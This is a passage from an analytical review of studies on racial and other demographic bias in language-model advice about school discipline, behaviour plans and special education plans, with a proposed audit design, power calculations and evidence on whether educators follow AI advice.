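Kush doesn't mention repeating any prompt, and the table lists five variants of each referral, so ChatGPT apparently answered each variant once. Kush also ran no statistical tests. If ChatGPT wrote "immediate" in 80 percent of its answers to a referral, whatever the student's race, the white student's answer would be the only one of the five without the word about 8 percent of the time. If each of the ten referrals had one such phrase, the chance of at least one contrast like this would be 57 percent, and real answers contain many phrases that could differ.

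The study therefore shows that the answers differed, but not that the racial labels caused the differences. ChatGPT 3.5 is also long out of date. But Kush prints all ten referrals, so anyone could run them hundreds of times on a current model.

The answers about the fight have another problem, which a comparison between groups can't detect. ChatGPT recommended first suspending every student, possibly for weeks, to give the principal time to investigate. We think this is poor advice whoever the student is, although the educators rated the advice on the fight 4.4 on average.

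Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, ran a larger test of whether models treat black girls as older and more culpable than white girls. They asked four models to invent profiles of two students, such as Erin and Latasha, who were "both acting out", and to assign them suspension or detention. The scenario had 240 prompts, with names and punishments in random order. GPT-4o's suspension rate was 16 percentage points higher for black girls than for white girls. If every pair had one suspension and one detention, this gap means that the black girl was suspended in 58 percent of pairs.

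The gap was 14 points for the larger Llama model, 9 for the smaller one and 4 for GPT-3.5. Only the gaps for GPT-4o and the larger Llama met the researchers' threshold for significance. None of the models showed a significant gap between Asian and white girls. GPT-4o's gap also didn't match the ratings it gave when Castleman and Korolova asked it directly to rate groups of girls on traits such as defiance. Its average ratings were lower for black girls than for white girls.

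The main weakness is that the models generated the conduct as well as the punishment. In one example from Llama, Erin talks back to teachers and gets a week of detention, while Latasha gets into a fight, damages property and gets a three-day suspension. Each punishment is reasonable for the conduct described. The score therefore combines differences in the conduct a model generates for each student with differences in how it punishes that conduct. An auditor could separate the two by keeping the generated profiles, swapping the names and asking for the punishments again.

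The invented conduct is still relevant to schools, because a teacher who types "Latasha was acting out again" and asks for a professional referral gives the model a similar opportunity to invent details of what happened.

### Behaviour plans and special education plans

In its August 2025 assessment, Common Sense Media (2025) examined four AI assistants built for teachers and rated the category a moderate risk overall. Its researchers tested MagicSchool's behaviour intervention tool and the Gemini shortcut in Google Classroom with a prompt about a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. According to Chalkbeat, they ran the prompt 50 times with white-coded names and 50 times with black-coded names, split evenly between male and female names.

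For Annie, Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses to aggression and reinforcement of desired behaviours. Kareem's plan advised the teacher to define expectations and teach replacement behaviours, but didn't mention reinforcement or how to respond to aggression. Robbie Torney, who directs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, thought the plans for black-coded names looked "pretty good" individually. He noticed the differences only when he compared the whole samples, as he told Prothero (2025), in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?*

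Chalkbeat describes the plans for black-coded names as more punitive. *Research highlights areas of concern with AI teacher assistants*, a summary by the California School Boards Association (CSBA), describes the suggestions for white students as more positive and less critical. These descriptions aren't equivalent, and none of the three published examples includes a punishment. An immediate response to aggression may be good practice. We think Kareem's plan is the clearest example of worse treatment, because it gives his teacher the least help.

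The assessment page and the press reports give examples but don't report how often "immediate" appeared in each group's plans. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the organisation often repeats prompts, but it doesn't describe a statistical test for comparing names. Fifty plans per group is enough to detect only a large difference. If "immediate" appeared in 30 percent of the plans for white-coded names, it would have to appear in about 57 percent of the other group's plans for a test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. The researchers also used a single prompt and don't appear to have measured how much the plans change when it is reworded.

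Google and MagicSchool both said they could not replicate the findings. Google told Education Week that it had turned off the shortcut as a precaution. MagicSchool, whose website promoted its assistant as "an unbiased tool to aid in decision-making for restorative practices", pointed to its bias warnings and said it was working with Common Sense Media to improve its bias detection.

In their statements to reporters, neither company said how many plans it had generated, which names it had used or how it had compared the results. The original differences may have been due to chance, or the companies may have tested updated models or looked for a different kind of difference. Without the details, we can't give much weight to either their failed replications or the original finding. Google's decision doesn't settle the question either, and it didn't stop teachers from getting such plans, since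 they can type the same request into Gemini themselves. As of July 2026, Common Sense Media's assessment page listed no retest.

A smaller study of a similar product does give rates. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, used Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI assistant, to write Individualized Education Programs for a child in a third-grade maths class who was "struggling in class" and "good at sports". Only the child's race or ethnicity changed. The tool seemed to return the same plan whenever the input was identical, so Hardy added extra spaces to the input to get different plans. This produced 69 usable plans, which Hardy coded by hand:

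| Recommendation | Black (25 plans) | Hispanic (23 plans) | White (21 plans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timers to keep the student on task | 48% | 4% | 10% |
| Consistent routines | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| Short-term behaviour goals | 68% | 61% | 24% |
| Small-group or one-to-one teaching | 28% | 43% | 81% |
| Tutoring | 4% | 0% | 29% |

The plans for the black child contained more ways of managing misbehaviour and less help with maths, although the input didn't mention any misbehaviour. Hardy tested 16 recommendations, so a few differences could be due to chance, but the gaps for timers, routines and small-group teaching would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. Routines and timers can help a child who is struggling, so the reduced help with maths is stronger evidence of worse treatment.

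However, Hardy entered the child's race in the field for a disability category. Few teachers would write "student is Black" there, and the model may have treated it as a description of the child's special needs. All the plans were also for one imaginary child and came from the July 2024 version of the product. Adding spaces shows how much the plans vary for that child, but not whether the same gaps would appear for a different child, such as one who is good at art.

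### Vague and detailed descriptions

Castleman and Korolova gave their models almost no information about the two girls, and Hardy's tool received little more about the child. Adamczyk and colleagues tested whether more information about a student reduces the differences. They wrote 900 descriptions of students, covering ten school decisions at nine levels of detail. Each description had 15 versions, one that said only "a student" and 14 that placed the student in a group defined by race and sex, class or immigrant background. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, answered three multiple-choice questions about each version, giving 243,000 answers.

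Group labels made less difference when the prompt described the student concretely (for example, with an 88 percent attendance rate and a grade average) than when it described them vaguely (for example, as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged"). On the four-point answer scale, a group's average differed from the unlabelled student's by 0.07 points with concrete descriptions and 0.19 with vague ones. These are mean absolute differences, which ignore whether a group did better or worse. Differences by class shrank from 0.31 points when the prompt gave only the label to 0.08 when it also gave average grades and attendance, and differences by race shrank from 0.15 to 0.06.

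Part of this reduction could be noise. A mean absolute difference is above zero even when there is no bias, because chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. For example, if two averages each came from 180 answers with a standard deviation of half a point, they would differ by about 0.04 points on average through chance alone. If vague descriptions make a model's answers more variable, they will increase this chance difference. Noise is unlikely to explain the largest gaps, though. When models were given only a label, they rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points below the unlabelled student's and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points above.

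When a description was vague and negative, models rated nearly every group higher than the unlabelled student for gifted programmes. Black boys scored 0.56 points higher, but this doesn't show that the models favoured black students over white ones. To measure the gap between two groups, an auditor has to compare them directly.

The study also has little data on discipline for its size, because only one of its 30 questions asked how severely to respond to a discipline referral. The six models together gave 8,100 answers to that question, or 540 per group and 60 per group at each level of detail. The main analysis left out the discipline scenario because the answers to its three questions weren't consistent enough to average. Adamczyk and colleagues analysed severity separately but don't give the result in the paper. They have released their data, so other researchers could calculate it.

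The closest published result comes from four scenarios, including the discipline referral, in which the models rated whether a student's problems came from a lack of effort or from outside circumstances. When descriptions were vague and positive, the models assigned working-class students 0.23 points more blame than the unlabelled student. When descriptions gave average grades and attendance, the models assigned working-class students 0.29 points less. Results for students from immigrant families reversed in the same way, and the added detail did not make the differences smaller for either group.

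Adamczyk and colleagues recommend that school products ask for detailed, objective information. This seems sensible for course placement, where grades are relevant and easy to supply. The advice is harder to apply to discipline, because the most obvious number to add is the number of earlier referrals, which may reflect past bias. A longer account of the incident also gives the teacher more room for loaded wording. We think a product should ask for specific facts, such as what the student said and how many times the teacher repeated an instruction, rather than just more text.

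### Clear and ambiguous incidents

A detailed description of an incident may still leave the right response unclear. A police dispatch audit by Guey and colleagues tested this with 15 pairs of emergency calls in English and Mandarin. The calls in each pair differed only in a reference to someone's race, sex or religious appearance. Eleven models rated the calls' priority on a five-level scale, giving 19,800 answers in total.

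The differences were about 14 times as large for ambiguous calls as for calls about violence in progress. The cue moved the average by at least half a level in 34 combinations of model, call and language, all of which involved ambiguous calls. The prompt set the priority level for violence in progress, and the models chose that level whoever the suspect was. A school's code of conduct can have a similar effect when it fixes one punishment for an offence. Shi and Zhu's results for North Carolina administrators are comparable, since the racial gap was much smaller for offences with a narrow range of punishments.

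Guey and colleagues seem to have divided the calls into these groups after seeing which ones produced no differences, which makes the contrast look more certain than it is. They also didn't measure a paraphrase baseline, so the larger differences in ambiguous calls don't by themselves show that the models were responding to race or religion.

The direction of the differences is more informative, because it was the same in several models. When a man left a bag at a subway station, a cue that he was Muslim raised the priority in nine of the 11 models in English. But a similar cue lowered the average priority when a man was loitering near a monument. Describing a man as black slightly raised the priority when he was harassing people outside a bar, and lowered it when he had followed a woman home. A single stereotype of black or Muslim men as dangerous would not produce this pattern.

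### Do models differ most on subjective infractions?

Many of the extra referrals that black students receive in schools are for defiance and disruption, and experiments on teachers that found racial gaps used similar behaviour. Kush's account suggests that ChatGPT follows the same pattern. The evidence is weak, partly because Kush's referrals for defiance and disrespect are also among the shortest. The one for disrespect says only that a junior-high boy is frequently disrespectful. The answers may have varied because the offence was subjective or because the referrals gave the model so little information.

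An auditor can separate these explanations by writing short and detailed referrals for both kinds of offence:

| | Little detail | More detail |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective infraction | "He was defiant in class." | "He ignored two requests to put his phone away, then said 'make me'." |
| Objective infraction | "He had a knife at school." | "He had a small folding knife in his bag and handed it over when asked." |

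If the gap between black and white students is large in the left column and small in the right, missing detail is probably the cause. If the gap is large in the top row even when the referral is detailed, the model resembles the adults more closely. None of the studies above made this comparison for discipline.

We think models' answers probably vary more with identity when the prompt leaves more room for judgement. The counselling and dispatch studies both suggest this, even though they used different models and tasks. We are much less sure that this variation consistently harms the students whom schools already punish most. Castleman and Korolova found harsher punishments for black girls, but the models they tested invented the behaviour being punished, and the dispatch results went in both directions.

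Results for one model can also change with the task. In the counselling study, GPT-5.2 was the least biased of the six models, with no significant difference for 13 of the 14 groups. But in the dispatch audit, GPT-5.2 lowered the priority by half a level when the man following a caller home was black. DeepSeek V3.2 was close to average in the counselling study but had the largest differences of the 11 models in the dispatch audit. A vendor therefore can't cite a good result on college advice as evidence that its product is even-handed about suspensions.

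Developers have released newer models since these tests. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant demographic gaps when they tested newer models on hiring, lending and triage. This makes large, consistent gaps in current models less likely, but those tasks have clearer criteria than referring a student for disrespect.

There is less evidence about sex and disability. Castleman and Korolova studied only girls, and Kush did not vary the student's sex. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) reports that models explain the same misconduct differently depending on whether a man or a woman did it, but its examples are adult conflicts, such as relationship disputes. Hardy studied special education plans but varied the child's race, not the disability. Tan and colleagues varied a learning disability label, but only when testing feedback on essays. We found no published test that compares the punishments a model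 suggests for the same outburst by a student with and without ADHD, or that checks whether the model mentions the disability review that a long suspension requires.

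## Combining the methods in one audit

We know of no published test of discipline advice that combines matched prompts, a paraphrase baseline and real referrals. An auditor could run one with the methods already described, in seven steps:

| Step | Problem it removes | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one question and one main outcome | Reporting whichever comparison happens to show a gap | Unequal treatment in other outcomes |
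| Sample incidents from real referrals | Unrealistic cases | Teachers' wording, and incidents nobody reported |
| Give every incident every identity, with several kinds of cue | Differences in conduct between groups, and dependence on one cue | Cues that also signal class |
| Add controls | Mistaking sensitivity to wording for bias, or a weak test for a fair model | Paraphrases that change the meaning |
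| Score answers with identities hidden | Bias in the coders | Answers that reveal the student's group |
| Analyse by incident | False precision from repeated answers | Too few incidents |
| Weight the results to a district and report them | Averages that describe no real school | Whether staff follow the advice |

### The design

Suppose a district wants to know whether a student's race or sex changes a product's advice when the referral is otherwise the same. The auditor's main outcome is whether the answer recommends an immediate suspension, and the main comparison is between black and white students. She writes both down before collecting data and treats all other outcomes and comparisons as secondary.

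She selects 60 incidents from the district's referrals, 30 for subjective infractions and 30 for objective ones, with no more than one from any teacher. Each incident appears with a black boy, a black girl, a white boy and a white girl, and conveys race in three ways: a name, an explicit label, or dialect in a short quotation from the student. Pronouns show the student's sex. The product answers each version ten times, which gives

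60 incidents × 2 races × 2 sexes × 3 cue types × 10 answers = 7,200 answers

In the versions with names, the auditor can use a different name for each of the ten answers, so that one unusual name can't produce the result. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this in their hiring, lending and triage audit by repeating the analysis without each name and each application in turn. No removal changed a main result by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

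The auditor can also vary how the administrator asks for advice. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models about 200 stereotype statements. On average, the models changed their choice for 10.5 percent of statements across three equivalent wordings of the same question, compared with 6.3 percent across three repeats of one wording. An audit with a single wording would miss some of this variation. The auditor could use five wordings twice each, as long as every group gets the same wordings with the same incidents.

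Auditors should test the product at its normal settings. Some auditors turn down a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to get more consistent results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it can change the average score and increase the variation between questions. Suppose a model recommends suspension 60 percent of the time for Darnell and 45 percent for Greg. With no randomness, it would probably recommend suspension every time for Darnell and never for Greg. If the rates were 90 and 75 percent, it would recommend suspension every time for both, and the audit would find no gap.

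### The controls

For the paraphrase baseline, the auditor takes the white boy's version of each incident and rewords it three times. Each paraphrase changes about as much text as one of the three cue types. At ten answers per paraphrase, this adds 1,800 answers. The baseline can change how the auditor interprets the results. When Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier study of racial bias in pain treatment, five demographic effects were statistically significant, but in four of those cases a harmless edit also had a significant effect.

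The auditor also needs to know whether these incidents can reveal a difference. She can add a relevant fact to the white boy's version, such as "this is his third referral this month", and collect another 600 answers. If the suspension rate hardly changes, the incidents are probably too clear-cut to reveal bias.

The planted-disparity arm needs no new answers. Changing three of each incident's 60 answers about black students to suspension plants a gap of 5 percentage points. The analysis should detect a gap of that size, but it might miss a 2-point gap. With all the controls, the audit uses 9,600 answers.

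If another language model scores the answers, its scores can be consistent but biased. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated ratings that favored longer student texts. Repeated ratings agreed closely, and the combined scores met the usual benchmarks for agreement with human raters. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with text length. An auditor should check whether the product writes longer answers about one group, and whether the scoring model treats long answers differently.

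### How many incidents the audit needs

The 7,200 answers are not independent, since there are 120 for each incident. A model may be harsher on Darnell for slamming a door but not for skipping class. The district wants to know about incidents in general, so the auditor calculates one black-white difference per incident and analyses those 60 differences.

Treating related observations as independent can greatly overstate an audit's precision. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect models' judgements, collected 8,387 bias scores from 63 test items and estimated that they held as much information as about 870 independent scores. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The same problem would arise if one teacher had written ten of the 60 referrals,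 and the auditor would then have to group the incidents by teacher.

The number of incidents needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is

N = [(1.96 + 0.84) × s ÷ δ]²

where *δ* is the gap and *s* is the standard deviation of the incident-level differences. If *s* is 12 percentage points, 60 incidents can detect a gap of about 4.3 points. Detecting 2 points takes about 282 incidents, since halving the gap quadruples the number required. The 12 points is an assumption, and the auditor should replace it with an estimate from a pilot study.

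The standard deviation has two parts. One is real variation in how much identity matters from incident to incident, and the other is noise from the model's randomness. Extra answers reduce only the noise. Suppose the model recommends suspension about 30 percent of the time for every incident. With 60 answers per race for each incident, noise alone would give a standard deviation of 8.4 points, which leaves 8.6 points of real variation. (The two combine as squares: 8.4² + 8.6² ≈ 12².) The choices then compare as follows:

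| Incidents | Answers per cell | Total answers | Smallest gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 7,200 | 4.3 points |
| 60 | 20 | 14,400 | 3.8 points |
| 60 | 100 | 72,000 | 3.3 points |
| 120 | 5 | 7,200 | 3.7 points |
| 120 | 10 | 14,400 | 3.1 points |
| 282 | 10 | 33,840 | 2.0 points |

An audit with 72,000 answers about 60 incidents is slightly worse at detecting a gap than one with 14,400 answers about 120 incidents. An auditor who treated the 72,000 answers as independent would wrongly think she could detect a gap of 1 point. However, adding incidents takes more work than collecting more answers, because someone has to redact each referral and check every version of it, so ten answers per cell is a reasonable compromise.

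Comparisons that use only part of the sample are less precise. With 30 incidents of each kind and the same standard deviation, the audit can detect a gap of about 6 points among subjective infractions alone. It can show that the gap is larger for subjective infractions than for objective ones only if the two gaps differ by almost 9 points. Results for a single cue type are also noisier because they use a third of the answers. An auditor interested mainly in subjective infractions should use them for most of the sample.

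In Kishore's simulation, four ratings were more reliable when they came from two models and two wordings than from one model and four wordings. Using more models would help a researcher who wants to describe language models in general. But a district that has bought one product needs to know about that product, and averaging its ratings with those of its competitors could hide its bias.

### From prompts to a district's risk ratio

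The sample is half subjective infractions because the auditor chose it that way, and few districts will have exactly that mix. To estimate the risk ratio a district would see among its referrals, she calculates the model's suspension rate for each kind of incident and weights it by that kind's share of the district's referrals:

group's rate = (subjective share × rate for subjective incidents) + (objective share × rate for objective incidents)

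Suppose the model recommends suspension for 12 percent of black students and 8 percent of white students in subjective incidents, and for 40 percent of each group in objective ones.

| | Black students | White students | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective incidents | 12% | 8% | 4 points | 1.50 |
| Objective incidents | 40% | 40% | 0 points | 1.00 |
| District with 70% subjective referrals | 20.4% | 17.6% | 2.8 points | 1.16 |
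| District with 30% subjective referrals | 31.6% | 30.4% | 1.2 points | 1.04 |

The same model looks almost even-handed in the second district and noticeably less so in the first. In a subjective incident, the model is 50 percent more likely to recommend suspension for a black student, but neither ratio shows this. The auditor should therefore publish the rates for each kind of incident, so that any district can apply its own weights.

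These figures would also be uncertain. With 30 subjective incidents and a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95 percent interval around the 4-point gap would run from −0.3 to 8.3 points. The auditor would need about 71 subjective incidents for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size.

The calculation uses the same weights for both groups, so the ratio reflects only the model's response to identity. It assumes that the sampled incidents in each category resemble the rest of the district's referrals in that category. If "subjective" covers eye-rolling in the sample but shouted threats in the district, the weights won't correct for the difference. Using more categories helps with this but leaves fewer incidents in each.

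### When the methods disagree

Suppose the audit finds a racial gap of 0.5 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −2 to 3. Suppose also that in the district's usage logs, the product recommended suspension for 36 percent of black students' referrals and 20 percent of white students', a gap of 16 points and a ratio of 1.8. A vendor might quote the first result and a critic the second, and both could be correct. If the logged cases resemble the test incidents, the identity cues explain at most about 3 of the 16 points. The rest would come from other parts of the prompts, such as more serious conduct, harsher wording or longer disciplinary histories.

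The auditor can investigate by swapping the identities in the logged prompts. If the swap produces a clear gap, the 60 incidents missed something about how staff use the product. For example, staff may mention a student's neighbourhood, or ask for advice at the end of a long conversation. If the swap produces almost no gap, the difference comes from the rest of the text. Blind ratings of severity, and accounts from people who didn't write the referral, can then help separate the student's conduct from the teacher's description of it.

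*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) separates the direct effect of a person's group on a decision from systemic discrimination, which reaches that decision through discrimination in other decisions. One of its field experiments shows how gender differences in the language of recommendation letters can lead to systemic discrimination in science and engineering hiring. Referrals can likewise carry bias into a model's advice.

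Their other experiment shows how racial discrimination can build up over several rounds of hiring, because employers discriminate more against inexperienced workers and experience strongly affects later hiring. Disciplinary records could have a similar effect if they reflect past bias. The auditor can measure how much the histories change the model's advice by running the logged prompts with and without them.

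The indirect part of a gap can be much larger than the direct part. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) analyses a 7.9-point racial gap in US mortgage denial rates. It attributes 6.1 points to financial measures such as income and credit scores, and 1.9 points to a direct effect of race. On that estimate, ending direct discrimination would leave about three-quarters of the gap. In discipline, we can't call the whole indirect part discrimination, because some of it may reflect real differences in conduct.

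The methods can also conflict the other way, with a gap in paired prompts but a reassuring ratio in the logs. Take the model that recommends suspension for 12 percent of black students and 8 percent of white students in subjective incidents, and for 40 percent of both groups in other incidents. If 70 percent of black students' referrals but only 50 percent of white students' are subjective, its overall suspension rates will be 20.4 percent for black students and 24 percent for white students. The ratio in the logs is then 0.85, which makes the model look lenient towards black students, although it never treats them more leniently than white students in the same kind of incident.

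We would give the paired result more weight when a district is deciding whether to keep a product, because it isolates the effect of a student's identity on the product's advice. The log ratio matters more when the district is deciding whether its discipline process needs attention. A district with a null paired result and a high log ratio should look first at its referrals.

### Whether staff follow the advice

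Biased advice affects a student's punishment only if someone acts on it. We found no randomised experiment in which educators received a model's advice about discipline, so the closest evidence comes from hiring and grading.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen job applicants. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two qualified candidates were white, two were black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. For high-status jobs, participants without advice chose mostly white candidates about half the time. That share rose to 90 percent when a simulated AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only the other qualified candidates. When the recommendations were less biased, the shares were 75 and 25 percent. In some conditions, the advice influenced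 even participants who rated it as poor.

This shows that human review doesn't reliably remove bias from a model's advice, but the experiment made the advice unusually easy to follow. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse candidate, and the participants were online volunteers with little time. An assistant principal may know the student and have firm views about what punishment swearing at a teacher deserves, and so may be less likely to follow the advice.

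Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10, with a randomly assigned label attributing the mark to either a colleague or an AI system. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

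When the mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks missed the fair one by an average of 1.39 points if it was labeled "colleague" and 1.59 if it was labeled "AI". The error under the AI label was 14 percent larger in these raw averages and 22 percent larger in Goulas and colleagues' regression, which adjusts for teachers' characteristics. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have missed by 3 points, so teachers corrected roughly half of the error under either label.

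When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the 95 percent interval for its effect, about −0.6 to 0.4 points, includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore too broad. The teachers also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, even when they left more of its harsh mark in place.

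If administrators behave in the same way, a model's unfairly harsh advice will survive review more often than the same advice from a colleague. Administrators may defer even more than the teachers did, because the teachers had what amounted to an answer key and no such key exists for defiance. The AI label also had a clear effect among humanities teachers, whose marking involves more judgement, and no significant effect among science and mathematics teachers, though the difference between subjects is uncertain. But administrators may defer less because a suspension has more serious consequences than a mark in a survey, and they may have to defend it to a parent.

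Experience may not protect against the problem. According to Chalkbeat, Common Sense Media has warned that novice teachers may rely more on AI-generated content because they are less able to spot its mistakes. But in the Greek experiment, the effect of the AI label didn't vary significantly with years of teaching. Even an experienced administrator can't see that a recommendation would have been milder if the student had a different name, because she sees only one version.

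How much a model's bias affects students depends on which advice administrators follow. Suppose that when administrators disregard the advice, they suspend 10 percent of students in each group. If they follow 90 percent of recommendations to suspend and 60 percent of milder ones, the 4-point gap in subjective incidents leads to a gap of about 3.5 points in actual suspensions. If they follow 60 percent of recommendations to suspend and 90 percent of milder ones, the gap in actual suspensions is about 2.5 points.

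Staff can also create a racial gap in suspensions when the model's advice has none. Suppose the model recommends suspension for 20 percent of white students and 20 percent of black students, and administrators overrule half of the recommendations for white students but only a quarter of those for black students. The school then suspends 10 percent of white students and 15 percent of black students. A district can detect this only if it records the final decision alongside the model's advice.

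Two registered trials should help answer the wider question of how teachers use AI advice. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to test whether a short explanation helps about 1,500 teachers accept good suggestions and reject bad ones. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned to have 3,000 teachers mark real student work under randomly assigned names. A third of the teachers would have no AI, a third an ordinary chatbot, and a third an assistant that gave either fair or harsh guidance. Comparing these groups would show whether AI advice widens or narrows name-based gaps in teachers' marking. The second trial was due to end in July 2026, but no results from either trial appear to have been published by early December.

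The same design would work for discipline. Researchers could give administrators the two-infraction vignettes with a black or a white student's name, and randomly decide who also sees a model's advice. The study would have to be large because researchers would be estimating a change in the racial gap. If administrators' ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a seven-point scale and the advice halved a one-point gap, detecting that change with 80 percent power would take about 1,130 administrators, nearly five times the 234 in the national study of principals.
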